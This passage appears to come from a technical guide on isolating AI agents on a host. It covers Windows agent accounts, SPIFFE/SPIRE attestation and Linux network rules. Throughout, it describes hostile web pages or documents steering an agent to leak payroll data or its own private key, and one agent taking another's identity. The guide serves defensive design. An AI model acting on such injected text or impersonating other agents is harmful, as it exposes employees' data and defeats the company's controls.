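Microsoft has begun to build agent identity into Windows. In October 2025, *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) announced separate standard accounts for agents, without administrator rights. Because an agent has its own account, Windows can apply different rules to it and to the person it works for. A user can share a folder with an agent as they would with a colleague and withdraw access later. According to Microsoft (2025), administrators can track these accounts with their usual account and event-log tools.

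The accounts came with an experimental feature called the agent workspace, which gives each agent a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Each agent also has its own permissions, and access granted to one doesn't pass to the others. The feature is off by default, and an administrator can turn it on only for all users of the device at once. Agents can ask for access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, and newer test versions let the user decide whether to allow this for each agent.

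The separation was incomplete. Agent accounts can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, such as the public user profiles, so two agents could exchange data there. On some managed machines, Windows also failed to remove profiles after the agent closed. Microsoft said it was working on a fix for this problem.

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy that lists what an agent may use, and the operating system enforces it with one of several kinds of isolation. Process isolation runs code in a restricted process within the user's environment. Session isolation gives the agent its own account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows assigns that account a local ID or an identity backed by Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and attributes everything the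 container does to that identity. The first release supported only sessions without user interaction.

In June, Microsoft's public code repository listed session isolation as experimental and available only on a test version of Windows. The policy format had settings for blocking outgoing traffic and filtering by host, but they didn't work on Windows yet. The repository also warned users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. Origin, which publishes security research, reviewed the source code that month and found ten isolation methods behind the common policy format. It documented how they are built but did not assess whether they can be bypassed.

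Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before it made MXC generally available. The removal shows that Microsoft is more confident in MXC, but it isn't a test of the boundary. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four kinds of container in the stable version: process, session, Linux and micro-VM, which is still experimental. Session containers now have their own account, desktop and clipboard. One MXC mode blocks and records forbidden operations. Another allows and records them, so developers can learn what an agent needs before they tighten its policy. On Windows, MXC keeps these records only for process containers.

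The cloud side of the identity system is less complete. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had postponed the Entra controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's, along with central policies through Intune, its device-management service. In November, Microsoft put forward MXC as its governance framework for agents (Noureen, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, 2026). Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes an Entra feature, available only in public preview, that creates agent identities, adjusts their permissions and removes them when they are no longer needed.

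Intune's control of local agents is also in preview. According to *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), Intune marks a device as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent, and Entra then blocks the device from accessing company data. This control again applies to the whole device, so if an employee installed an unapproved agent on the machine that runs B, B would lose access too.

Separate accounts also don't cover every agent on Windows. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent directed by a developer still runs in the developer's session. Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens, which helps an investigator work out what it did. A tag doesn't stop one agent from reading another's files, so two coding agents in the same session need containers with different policies. Tool servers can be better separated. Microsoft documents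 that a contained tool server runs in its own session under a separate agent account if the developer has packaged and registered it as Windows requires.

### Several sub-agents in one process

None of these methods can separate sub-agents that run as loops inside one harness. Suppose agent B asks a sub-agent to check a tax rule on the public web. If both run in one process, a network rule that lets the sub-agent reach the web lets B reach it too. The two may also send their requests over the same open connection.

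Running each agent in its own thread doesn't isolate the agents from one another. Linux can give the threads of a process different user IDs or network namespaces, but the threads share memory, so code running in one can read another's credentials or write to its connections. Many harnesses also run all their agent loops in turn on a single thread.

One solution is to run each sub-agent as its own process, with its own account and namespace. The harness then has to send instructions and receive results as messages, since it no longer shares memory with the sub-agent. Separate processes also use more memory. The harness that Zheng and colleagues measured used about 185 MB, so eight copies would need up to about 1.5 GB. Starting each process also takes time, and a sub-agent may have only one small question to answer. Android similarly lets an app run one of its services in an isolated process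 that has none of the app's own permissions.

A simpler option is to keep the agent loops together and separate only their tools. The harness, through the privileged launcher, runs each sub-agent's shell commands under a different account, which covers much of what coding agents do. Connections that the harness opens itself, including those to the model API, still look the same to the kernel whichever sub-agent they are for. The harness can attach a different credential to each sub-agent's requests, and a proxy or service can check it. This works for protocols such as HTTP that carry a credential with each request, but not for arbitrary network connections.

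Both simpler measures depend on the harness, which holds the rights of all its sub-agents. How acceptable this is depends on what an attacker can change. A malicious web page can influence what the model asks for, but it doesn't by itself change the harness's code. The separation can therefore hold if the harness uses its own records to decide which sub-agent made a request and ignores any name in the model's text. It fails if a sub-agent can run code inside the harness, for example through a plug-in, or edit its configuration files. Separate processes are safer for sub-agents that read untrusted content and have very different permissions.

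Separate processes still exchange messages. The sub-agent that checks the tax rule may return text from a malicious page, and that text may lead B to include salary data in its next question. The sub-agent can then send the data to the web, even though B cannot reach the web and the sub-agent cannot reach the payroll database. To make this harder, the company can restrict the messages as well as the connections, for example by letting B choose only from a fixed list of questions that contain no payroll data.

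## Proving which agent is running: workload attestation

When agents A, B and C run under separate accounts, the kernel on the example host can tell them apart. The payroll database runs on another machine and has no access to that kernel's records, so it needs evidence that agent B opened a connection before accepting it.

Agent B can't prove its identity by stating its name, because agent C can state the same name. A password is better, but the company has to deliver it to B and store it where C can't read it. If a separate service hands out the passwords, that service has to recognise B too, which takes another password. Engineers call the first secret in this chain "credential zero" (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a document for the CNCF's security group).

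Workload attestation lets an agent get a credential without already holding a secret. A trusted program on the host looks up which process is asking for the credential and which account that process runs under. If these match an entry an administrator has registered, the program issues the credential.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE work

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying running software, which it calls workloads. Each workload gets a name such as spiffe://company/agent-b, where "company" is the trust domain, the organisation or environment that issues the names, and "agent-b" identifies the workload. The workload proves its name with a short-lived signed document called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares an SVID to a passport, which has to resist forgery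 and clearly belong to the person presenting it.

SPIRE is software that implements the standard. It consists of a central server, which signs the documents, and a program on every host. The project calls that program the SPIRE agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "node service" is a less confusing name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a workload gets its identity:

1. An administrator registers each identity with the server, along with the host where it may be used and the properties a process must have to receive it. SPIRE calls these properties selectors.
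2. The node service starts and proves to the server which machine it runs on. In Amazon's cloud, it sends an identity document that Amazon gives each virtual machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. On the company's own hardware, it can use a key in a security chip or a single-use code from the server. The server then gives the node service its own certificate.
3. The server sends the node service the entries for that host. For each one, the node service requests a signed certificate and stores it.
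4. A process, such as agent B's harness, connects to a local socket, a communication point that only programs on the same host can reach.
5. The node service asks the kernel for the process ID of the caller. It uses that ID to look up other properties, such as the caller's account or container.
6. The node service compares these properties with the registered selectors. If they match, it returns the certificate, its private key and the public keys needed to check other workloads' certificates.
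7. The node service replaces the certificate before it expires and sends the new one to the process.

The process supplies no information for the check. SPIFFE's standard forbids the local service from requiring a password or key, since a new process has neither. The request for a certificate has no parameters, according to SPIFFE's description of the interface, so agent C can't ask for agent B's certificate.

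The standard also protects against malicious pages that trick an agent with web tools into fetching an address that leads to the local service. The service must reject any request that lacks a fixed extra header, so an attacker who controls only the address can't use the service. This doesn't stop an agent that runs shell commands, because a command can add the header.

Certificates last one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the node service renews them halfway through. A certificate in use has 30 to 60 minutes left, so a thief could use a stolen certificate and key for that long. If the server fails, the agents keep working for roughly 30 minutes. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting for surviving longer outages. It requires renewal at least 12 hours after issue and with at least 24 hours of validity left, so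 certificates would have to last at least 36 hours. A thief could then use a stolen certificate and key for a day or more.

### What the selectors identify

The security of the identity depends mainly on the selectors. SPIRE has built-in modules that look up properties from the operating system, Docker, Kubernetes and systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems.

| Property | What it identifies | When two agents match the same selector |
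|---|---|---|
| User account or group | Everything that runs under it | They run from one login or share a group |
| Path or digest of the executable | The program file that made the call | They use the same program |
| Docker image | The files the container started with | They are copies of one agent |
| Docker label | A tag chosen by whoever started the container | Someone reuses the tag |
| Kubernetes service account | All pods assigned to that account | Their pods use the same account |
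| systemd unit | A service defined on the host | They start as parts of one service |

The digest in the table is a SHA-256 fingerprint of the program file, which changes if anyone changes the file. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because many agents run in an interpreter. The harness that Zheng and colleagues measured was a Node.js process, so its digest would identify Node.js, not the agent's own code. Agents A and B would match the same digest if both ran on that version of Node.js, and so would any Node.js script that either of them started. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, also considers the executable when it decides which connections to allow, so the same caution applies there.

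SPIRE doesn't look up paths and digests unless an administrator turns this on. According to *Agent plugin*, SPIRE's documentation for the Unix module, the node service then needs permission to inspect other accounts' processes, which usually means running as root. If it can't find the path, the whole attestation fails. A hostile process could also slow the node service down by making it compute digests of very large files. The module has a size limit to prevent this, but it is off by default.

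Docker labels are only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can start containers. If agent C controls Docker, it can start a container with B's label and receive B's identity. The image is harder to imitate, but C could start B's image and give it different instructions.

### Agents A and B with separate identities

Suppose agent A runs under user ID 2001 and agent B under user ID 2002. Both belong to group 1000, which the company uses for shared files. Adapting the commands in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an administrator registers them like this, where host-1 is the identity of the host's node service:

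```
spire-server entry create -parentID spiffe://company/host-1 \
    -spiffeID spiffe://company/agent-a -selector unix:uid:2001
spire-server entry create -parentID spiffe://company/host-1 \
    -spiffeID spiffe://company/agent-b -selector unix:uid:2002
```

When B's harness calls the socket, the node service finds user ID 2002 and group ID 1000. The first entry requires user ID 2001, so it doesn't match. The second one matches, and B receives a certificate for agent-b. Agent A receives one for agent-a in the same way. Agent C runs under user ID 2003, which has no entry, so the node service refuses its request.

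The payroll database can now require a certificate and accept only agent-b. When B connects, the database checks the certificate's signature, expiry time and name, and confirms that B holds the matching private key.

Child processes run under the agent's account, so they can get its identity too. This is useful when B connects through a database tool it started. It's a risk for A, because any installation script in a package that A downloads can call the socket and receive A's certificate. The administrator could add a selector for the harness's executable, which would exclude most of these scripts but also A's legitimate tools.

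### Agents A and B with the same identity

If the administrator uses the group as the selector, as SPIFFE's example does with group 1000, a single entry called spiffe://company/agent with the selector unix:gid:1000 matches both agents. The payroll database has to accept this name for B to work, so it also accepts A. The cryptography works correctly, but the name shows only that the program belongs to the group, so it can't distinguish A from B any better than the address 192.0.2.10 did.

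This mistake is harder to notice when the administrator creates separate entries for agent-a and agent-b but gives both the selector unix:gid:1000. The node service returns every identity that a process qualifies for, so A and B each receive both certificates, and A can present the one for agent-b. Because the list of entries still shows two names, anyone who checks it may conclude that the agents are separate. A program that doesn't choose between its identities uses a default one, so the only symptom may be that B can't reach the database because it presented the certificate for agent-a.

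To fix this, the administrator has to change or delete the broad entry. Adding a stricter entry doesn't help, because a process must satisfy all the selectors within an entry but needs to match only one entry to receive the identity. If one entry for agent-b requires group 1000 and another requires group 1000 and user ID 2002, A still gets the identity through the first.

SPIRE has a command that shows which identities a process receives. Running it under each agent's account is a quick check, and with the separate entries above, it should return exactly one name per account. But the command checks its own process, so it may miss an identity that depends on the harness's executable path.

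### Telling two copies of one agent apart

The entries above treat all copies of agent B as the same agent, because every copy runs under user ID 2002. If the payslip copy and the payment copy need different permissions, they need different selectors. The copies could run under separate accounts, in containers with different labels or as separate systemd services. The program that starts the copies should set these properties, so that the agents can't choose their own.

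The company can also register a new identity for every run. By default, the server reloads its entries every 5 seconds and the node service fetches changes every 5 seconds, so a new entry may take about 10 seconds to reach the host. An agent that asks sooner is refused and has to try again. The launcher should delete the entry when the run ends. SPIRE lets an administrator set an expiry time on an entry, but its documentation describes this as a data management feature and warns against treating it as a security feature.

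Sub-agents that run as loops inside one process share its identities, because the node service identifies the process that connected to the socket. The harness could request a separate token for each sub-agent, but the process would need to qualify for all of them.

### Certificates that need a key and tokens that don't

SPIRE can issue a certificate or a token, and the two differ in what someone can do with a copy. An X.509 certificate, the kind HTTPS websites use, contains the workload's name and a public key. Agent B proves that the certificate is its own by signing data with the matching private key when it opens the connection. The private key never crosses the network, so someone who copies only the certificate can't use it to impersonate agent B.

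A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed piece of text that a program can attach to a single request. It is normally a bearer token, so whoever holds it can use it. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires each token to name the services it is for (its audience) and to have an expiry time. These requirements limit the damage from a stolen token but don't prevent its use. If B gets one token for both the payroll database's API and an internal reporting service, the reporting service can send that token to the payroll API and pass as B. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends naming only one service per token.

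Bearer tokens are still useful because many existing services accept them and intermediaries can forward them. If a proxy ends the encrypted connection from B and opens a new one to the service, the service doesn't receive B's certificate, but the proxy can pass on the token. Vega advises using certificates where possible and tokens where something like a proxy makes certificates unusable.

The Workload Identity Token (WIT), a newer format, travels with each request like a JWT, but it contains a public key, and the sender must also prove that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification forbids services from accepting the token without that proof.

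| | X.509 certificate | JWT bearer token | Workload Identity Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it authenticates | A connection | A request | A request |
| Proof of a private key | Yes, when the connection opens | No | Yes, with each request |
| What a copy allows without the key | Nothing | Use at every named service until it expires | Nothing, unless the thief also has a reusable proof |
| Lifetime | One hour by default in SPIRE | Five minutes by default in SPIRE | Typically minutes to hours |
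| Support in SPIRE | Standard | Standard | Experimental and off by default |

The strength of a WIT also depends on what the proof covers. If the proof names only the recipient, someone who intercepts it can use it to send that recipient a different request. Tying the proof to one action and its parameters prevents this, provided the recipient compares the proof with the request.

The standard also allows an issuer to give the same WIT, or tokens with the same key, to several copies of a workload on one host. Two copies of B could then look identical in the payroll database's logs, unless the company gives each copy its own name.

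Proof of possession doesn't protect a key that the agent gives away. SPIRE gives the process its private key unencrypted. If a malicious document causes agent B to run a command that fetches its certificate and key, and to send both to a website, the attacker can use them until the certificate expires. An address rule on the payroll database would still block an attacker connecting from outside the company. A separate program that holds the key and makes connections for B would protect the key better, as long as B can't read that program's memory or files. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, note that such helpers generally run within the same security boundary as the application, where they add little protection.

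### Software evidence and hardware evidence

The evidence about accounts, files and containers comes from software on the host, mainly the kernel. Cappos and colleagues analysed an early version of SPIRE and listed container escapes and kernel exploits among the capabilities an attacker could use against it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, advises organisations to assume that anyone with root access to a host can obtain every identity issued there. In the example, an agent with administrator commands could get the identities of both A and B, whatever selectors the company chose.

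SPIRE lets an administrator authorise a program to request identities on behalf of other workloads, and its documentation warns that this program can impersonate all of them. The SPIRE server's database also needs protection, because an attacker who can change it can register new identities.

Hardware evidence relies on a key that ordinary software can't extract from a chip. The most common source is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an equivalent function built into the processor. As a computer starts, each stage computes a digest of the next one, such as the boot loader or the kernel, and adds it to a register in the TPM. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice, because the chip calculates:

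new value = hash(old value, new digest)

A remote system sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register values. If the register values match those of an approved system, the machine started the expected software. The registers don't show what happened later, so the values may stay the same even if an attacker exploits the kernel an hour after start-up.

A host can have a TPM without anyone checking these values. SPIRE's built-in TPM module uses the chip to prove that the node service runs on a particular machine, which stops a thief from copying the node's credentials to another machine. It doesn't check which kernel the machine started.

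A confidential virtual machine protects against the operator of the physical computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's software can't read it. The processor also computes a digest of the memory's initial contents and signs a report with a key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. The report shows which image the virtual machine started from, but not what its programs did afterwards. The verifier must also check that the report belongs to the machine at the other end of its encrypted connection, because an attacker could otherwise pass on a genuine report from another machine.

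Both kinds of hardware evidence usually describe a whole machine. If agents A and B run in one confidential virtual machine, the processor's report is the same for both, and only the kernel inside can distinguish them. Some Intel processors can measure an enclave, a protected region inside a single process, but an ordinary agent harness doesn't run in one. Linux can also add a digest of each program it runs to a TPM register. This can show, for example, that Node.js ran on the host, but not which agent opened a connection.

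The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together. The hardware evidence shows that the host started an approved kernel, and that kernel identifies which process made the request. The company could run an agent as sensitive as B alone in a confidential virtual machine, so that the hardware report describes only B's environment. This takes more memory and administration, and makes most sense if the company doesn't want to trust the operator of the physical machine.

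### What attestation can't show

Attestation doesn't detect that a malicious document has misled agent B. B's account, executable and container stay the same, so the node service keeps renewing B's certificate, and the database accepts B's queries because they come from B.

Attestation also provides little evidence that the agent's instructions are sound. A digest of the executable doesn't cover the prompt, the list of tools or the model. An image digest covers a prompt that the company built into the image, but not one that the agent loads at start-up. If the model runs on a provider's servers, it can change without any change on the host. Even a complete digest would show only that the company is running the version it approved, and the reviewers might have missed a mistake in it.

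Finally, an agent's identity doesn't determine which connections it should be allowed to make. Vega lists authorization, network identity and network policy enforcement as outside the scope of SPIFFE and SPIRE. If the company installed SPIRE and changed nothing else, all 12 agent-destination pairs from the example would remain open. The company runs the payroll database and the code server, so it could make both check certificates. C could then still open a network connection to the database, but the database would reject it before accepting any queries.

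Public websites normally don't check the company's certificates, so to stop B from sending salary records to such a site, the company has to block the connection on the host or at a proxy. An attested identity helps here only if the program that blocks the connection uses it.

### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

Most of the standards work treats an AI agent as a kind of workload. The main group is the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), which Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* dates to March 2024. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), a draft from the group, defines the Workload Identity Token (WIT) and a matching certificate. The July version is a work in progress and expires on 3 January 2027. SPIFFE's version of the token uses the same format with stricter rules, so software that accepts the IETF's tokens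 can also accept SPIFFE's. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (2025), a companion draft, specifies a proof of possession that covers one HTTP request.

The most relevant draft for agents is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. It recommends ways to combine WIMSE with OAuth 2.0, the common standard for giving software limited access to a service, and proposes no new protocol. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a February working copy of the draft, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically ties the identifier to that agent. A company that follows this rule still has to decide whether two copies of agent B count as one agent or two.

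The latest version dates from 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. It is an individual submission that the IETF hasn't endorsed, so companies may have to change anything they build on its details. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, Huawei, 2026) takes a similar approach, but that version of the draft expired on 1 September.

Another draft, IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), would let a program use its SPIFFE credential to request access from an OAuth server. This could remove one of the long-lived secrets that agents often keep in files. If the bank supported the method, Agent B would prove its identity with a certificate from SPIRE and receive a short-lived access token for the bank's service.

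US government work is less specific. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents and asked for comments. It proposed a demonstration project using existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth, but set no requirements. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, CISA and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity with unique keys or certificates. SecureW2 sells certificate services, but the advice fits the example host, where agents sharing a key could not be told apart.

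The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper concludes that existing standards work for simple cases, such as one agent acting for one user within one organisation. Harder cases include agents that pass tasks to other agents or work across several organisations.

### What cloud providers issue to agents

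The large cloud providers have moved ahead of the standards, and they define an agent's identity differently. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore creates a workload identity for each agent a customer deploys to it. Google's agent runtime can give each deployed agent a SPIFFE name and a certificate, and can tie the agent's access tokens to that certificate so that a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Both identify the deployed agent, so copies of an agent running at the same time share one identity.

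Microsoft Entra lets an organisation create an account for each agent, but these accounts have no credentials of their own. A parent object, called a blueprint, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the agents created from it. If agents A and B share a blueprint and can both use its credentials, either can obtain a token for the other. They should therefore have separate blueprints, or a trusted service should hold the credentials and request tokens for them.

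These services mainly cover agents that run on the provider's platform or register with its directory. They can't distinguish A, B and C on the company's own host unless something there first establishes which process is which. SPIRE can do that and also connect the resulting identities to a cloud account. For example, it can publish its public keys to AWS, which can then grant temporary access to cloud resources to agents that present SPIRE certificates. If the certificates for A and B carry different names, the company can give each agent different rights in AWS.

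## Writing network rules for processes instead of addresses

A public website won't check agent B's certificate, so the host has to refuse some connections itself, using rules that apply to B's processes. Linux offers several ways to write these rules, which differ in how precisely they can specify the sender and the destination.

### Matching the user account

nftables is the packet filter built into the Linux kernel. Netfilter's *Man page of NFT* (2023) describes an "output" hook that processes the packets local programs send. A rule there can test the user ID that belongs to the sending socket. Suppose agents A, B and C run under user IDs 2001, 2002 and 2003, the company's internal services all have addresses in 198.51.100.0/24, and the model API is at 203.0.113.5:

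```
table inet agents {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority filter; policy accept;
    meta skuid { 2001, 2002, 2003 } ip daddr 127.0.0.53 udp dport 53 accept
    meta skuid 2001 ip daddr 198.51.100.30 tcp dport 443 accept
    meta skuid 2002 ip daddr 198.51.100.20 tcp dport 5432 accept
    meta skuid { 2001, 2002 } ip daddr 203.0.113.5 tcp dport 443 accept
    meta skuid 2003 ip daddr != 198.51.100.0/24 tcp dport 443 accept
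    meta skuid { 2001, 2002, 2003 } reject
  }
}
```

The kernel checks the rules in order. The first lets all three agents look up names through the host's DNS service. The next three let A reach the code server, B the payroll database, and both the model API. Agent C can reach every address outside the company, including the model API. The last rule rejects all other traffic from the three accounts and doesn't affect the host's other programs. These rules remove all six excess pairs.

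The DNS line is the weak spot because the local DNS service sends its queries under its own account. B could hide salary data in the names it looks up, and no rule for account 2002 would apply to the outgoing packets. The company has to limit which names that service will look up. The rules also depend on the model API keeping its address. If the provider changes the address, A and B stop working, and if thousands of sites share it, A and B can reach those too. A proxy that checks names avoids both address problems.

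Agents in their own network namespaces need different rules. Their packets reach the host's firewall as forwarded traffic, which skips the output hook, and the account match doesn't work across namespaces. The administrator can instead match the virtual interface that each agent's traffic arrives through. This identifies the agent just as well if only that agent can use the interface.

### Matching the control group

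Account rules can't separate two copies of agent B that share user ID 2002. If the launcher puts the payslip copy and the payment copy in their own control groups, two lines can replace the single payroll line above (203.0.113.80 stands for the bank):

```
socket cgroupv2 level 2 "agents/b-payslips" ip daddr 198.51.100.20 tcp dport 5432 accept
socket cgroupv2 level 2 "agents/b-payments" ip daddr 203.0.113.80 tcp dport 443 accept
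```

The level is a group's depth in the tree, so "agents" is at level 1 and the two copies are at level 2. For many agents, *nftables support for cgroup v2 filtering by path* (Neira Ayuso, 2021) suggests a verdict map, a table in which the kernel looks up the group to find the action to take.

The firewall matches a socket's group, which can differ from its process's current group. According to Debian's *libxt_cgroup.man*, the manual for the same match in the older tool iptables, each socket belongs to the group of the process that created it. A developer testing this feature moved an open SSH session into a new group and found that the new group's rule didn't match the session's traffic. Heo (2015), in *sock, cgroup*, replied that a socket stays in its original group until it closes, even if its process moves. Moving a misbehaving agent C into a "blocked" group therefore stops its new connections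 but not its open ones. To stop those, the administrator has to change the rules for C's old group.

nftables stores a group as a number, which it looks up from the path when the rule loads. The group must exist by then. If the launcher deletes the group and makes a new one with the same name for the next run, the old rule no longer matches. With an allow rule, the new run gets no access and somebody soon notices. With a block rule, the new run gets access that the administrator thinks it lacks. The launcher should create the group, load the rules and only then start the agent.

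Until recently, rules written inside a container had a similar fault. A container may treat a group deep in the host's tree as the top of its own tree, so a group's level inside the container differs from its level on the host. Westphal (2024), in *netfilter*, gives the example of a rule for a group called "foo" at level 1 inside a container and supplies a kernel change to make it match. On a kernel without this change, such a rule can load without an error and match nothing.

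systemd offers a shorter way to the same result. It can attach an address filter to a service's control group, so an agent B that runs as a service needs only the settings `IPAddressDeny=any` and an `IPAddressAllow=` line for each permitted address. These settings don't cover ports. *ProcRoute* describes them as limited to long-running services with fixed address lists, but systemd can also run a single command as a temporary service with the same settings, which suits a launcher that starts agents one task at a time.

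### Landlock: rules a program sets for itself

An administrator has to set all of these rules. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, lets an ordinary process restrict itself, and the kernel applies the restriction to every child that the process then starts. A process can add restrictions later but can't remove any (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A harness could use Landlock to confine each tool before the tool's code runs.

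Landlock's network rules can restrict TCP connections by port but not by address, so a process can limit itself to port 443 but not to particular machines on that port. In the example, A and C use only port 443, so Landlock can block both from reaching the payroll database on port 5432. The other four excess pairs remain, because the code server, the public web and the model API all use port 443.

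Limits on UDP came later than limits on TCP. A program that needs DNS has to allow TCP connections to port 53, UDP messages to port 53, and binding to port 0, since the kernel picks a source port for each query.

Older kernels lack some of these limits. Salaün recommends that programs check the Landlock version and drop whatever the kernel doesn't support, so that the same program runs everywhere. This is sensible for a desktop application whose author wants some extra protection, but risky for a company that relies on the limit, because on an old kernel the agent would start normally with no network restriction. The launcher should refuse to start the agent if the kernel lacks TCP rules (version 4 of the interface) or UDP rules (version 10).

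Landlock can also keep installation scripts from fetching A's certificate through SPIRE's local socket. Since version 9, Landlock has let a process give up the right to connect to such sockets, so A's harness could run package installations under a ruleset that blocks connections to SPIRE's socket. The scripts would still have web access, but they could get the certificate only if another of A's processes gave it to them.

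The kernel allows at most 16 nested layers of restrictions. If a harness starts sub-agents, which start tools, which start their own sandboxes, each time one of them restricts itself it uses up a layer.

### Running a small program at each connection

eBPF is a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe to run. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* covers programs that an administrator attaches to a control group. The kernel runs them whenever a process in that group calls connect() or sends a UDP message. The program can read the destination address, port and protocol, and it can look up the caller's control group, user ID and command name. It then allows the call or refuses it, and it can even change the destination. This one lets agent B reach the payroll database:

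```
SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int agent_b(struct bpf_sock_addr *ctx)
{
    if (ctx->user_ip4 == bpf_htonl(0xC6336414) &&  /* 198.51.100.20 */
        ctx->user_port == bpf_htons(5432))
        return 1;                                  /* allow */
    return 0;                                      /* refuse */
}
```

A usable version would also allow the model API. It would read its destinations from a table in kernel memory, so that the administrator could change them without loading a new program.

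The program acts earlier than a firewall rule. B's process gets an error from connect() and sends no packet, whereas if a firewall drops the packet, the process waits until the connection times out. The program also has access to the process that made the call, so its log can include the process ID and command. It works in any network namespace because the administrator attaches it to a control group.

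The administrator has to cover every route, though. IPv6 connections and UDP messages each need their own program, or B can still use them. A process that can build raw packets doesn't need to call connect(), so the agents must not have that right. The program also has to allow or block each connection immediately, so holding one open while a person decides requires a proxy or an approval service.

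| Mechanism | How it recognises the sender | How it limits the destination | When the kernel checks | Excess pairs left in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account rule | User ID of the socket | Address and port | Every packet | 0 of 6 |
| Control-group rule | Group that created the socket | Address and port | Every packet | 0 of 6 |
| Landlock | The process that restricted itself, and its children | Port only | Each connection | 4 of 6 |
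| eBPF connect program | Control group, account, command | Address and port, or any test the program can compute | Each connection | 0 of 6 |

For three long-lived agents with separate accounts, the account rules are enough, and they are the easiest to read and audit. Control groups or an eBPF program become worthwhile when several copies of an agent need different permissions.

### Filtering by application on Windows

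The Windows firewall can also apply rules to a program. Microsoft's *Application Layer Enforcement (ALE)* describes the part of the Windows filtering system that checks connections as programs open them. Only this part can filter by the program's file name and by the user.

A rule that matches a file name, like SPIRE's executable selector, can't separate two agents that both run on Node.js. Microsoft also documents application tags, which are labels an administrator chooses and Windows attaches to running processes that pass the administrator's policy. According to Petri, firewall rules managed through Intune can refer to such a tag instead of a file path. Two copies of one program would presumably still get the same tag. The user condition is more promising for separating them, because Windows can now run agents under their own accounts.

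After a policy change, Windows, unlike a Linux connect program, rechecks an existing connection at the next packet in either direction. An administrator who withdraws a permission can therefore cut off traffic that is already flowing.

### ProcRoute, a complete design

*ProcRoute*, by Arul Thileeban Sagayam of Bloomberg, combines these parts in one system. Sagayam designed it for desktop applications on a company VPN and doesn't discuss AI agents. Many companies send only internal traffic through the VPN, while the laptop reaches the internet directly. Once the VPN installs its routes, any program on the laptop can use them, including one that an employee started by opening a phishing attachment. The example host has the same problem, with 192.0.2.10 in place of the laptop's VPN address.

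The design has three elements:

- A principal is an application, such as a browser with its helper processes. Each principal has its own control group. An ordinary process outside these groups has no principal.
- A resource is a block of addresses with a protocol and a range of ports, such as 198.51.100.20, TCP, port 5432.
- The internal set, I, contains the addresses that ProcRoute protects.

An administrator gives each principal a list of resources. There are only grants and no block rules, so taking something away means shortening the list. For a process pid and a destination dst, the decision is:

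allow(pid, dst) =
- true, if dst is outside I
- true, if dst is inside I, the process has a principal, and one of that principal's grants covers dst
- false, in every other case

Exactly one line applies to each combination of process and destination, so the rules cover every connection. If a process that nobody considered tries to reach an internal address, the last line applies.

An eBPF program computes this inside connect() and the UDP send calls, in six steps:

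1. It reads the destination address, port and protocol.
2. It looks up the address in the internal set and allows the connection if the address isn't there.
3. It looks up the principal for the caller's control group and refuses if there is none.
4. If the principal requires a particular executable, it checks that ProcRoute has verified the caller's program file, and refuses otherwise.
5. It looks for a grant to this principal that covers the address, and refuses if there is none.
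6. It compares the port and protocol with the grant, then allows or refuses.

A refused program gets a permission error, and ProcRoute records the process ID, command, control group, principal, destination and time.

On the example host, the company's internal addresses would make up the set I. Agent C has no grant for the payroll database, so step 5 refuses its connection. A can't reach the database either, and neither B nor C can reach the code server. The public web is outside I, so step 2 lets A and B use it, and B can still send salary records to a website. Two of the six excess pairs remain because the design deliberately doesn't restrict internet access.

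The administrator could close this gap by putting every address into I and granting C the public web. Since there are no block rules, that grant must leave out the company's own addresses. Cutting 198.51.100.0/24 out of the whole IPv4 range leaves 24 blocks, so C would need 24 grants, which a script can generate.

### How a process gets its principal, and keeps it

The design depends on each process being in the right control group. If a controller starts a program and then moves it, the program could open a connection before the move, and the socket would stay with the old group. ProcRoute uses a feature of Linux 5.7 and later that creates a process directly in a chosen group, before any of its code runs.

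An ordinary process can't switch groups afterwards, because root owns ProcRoute's groups and no user has the right to change them. A process can sometimes create a new group elsewhere, but that group has no principal. So C can't move itself into B's group, as it could in the set-up where all three agents run in one login session.

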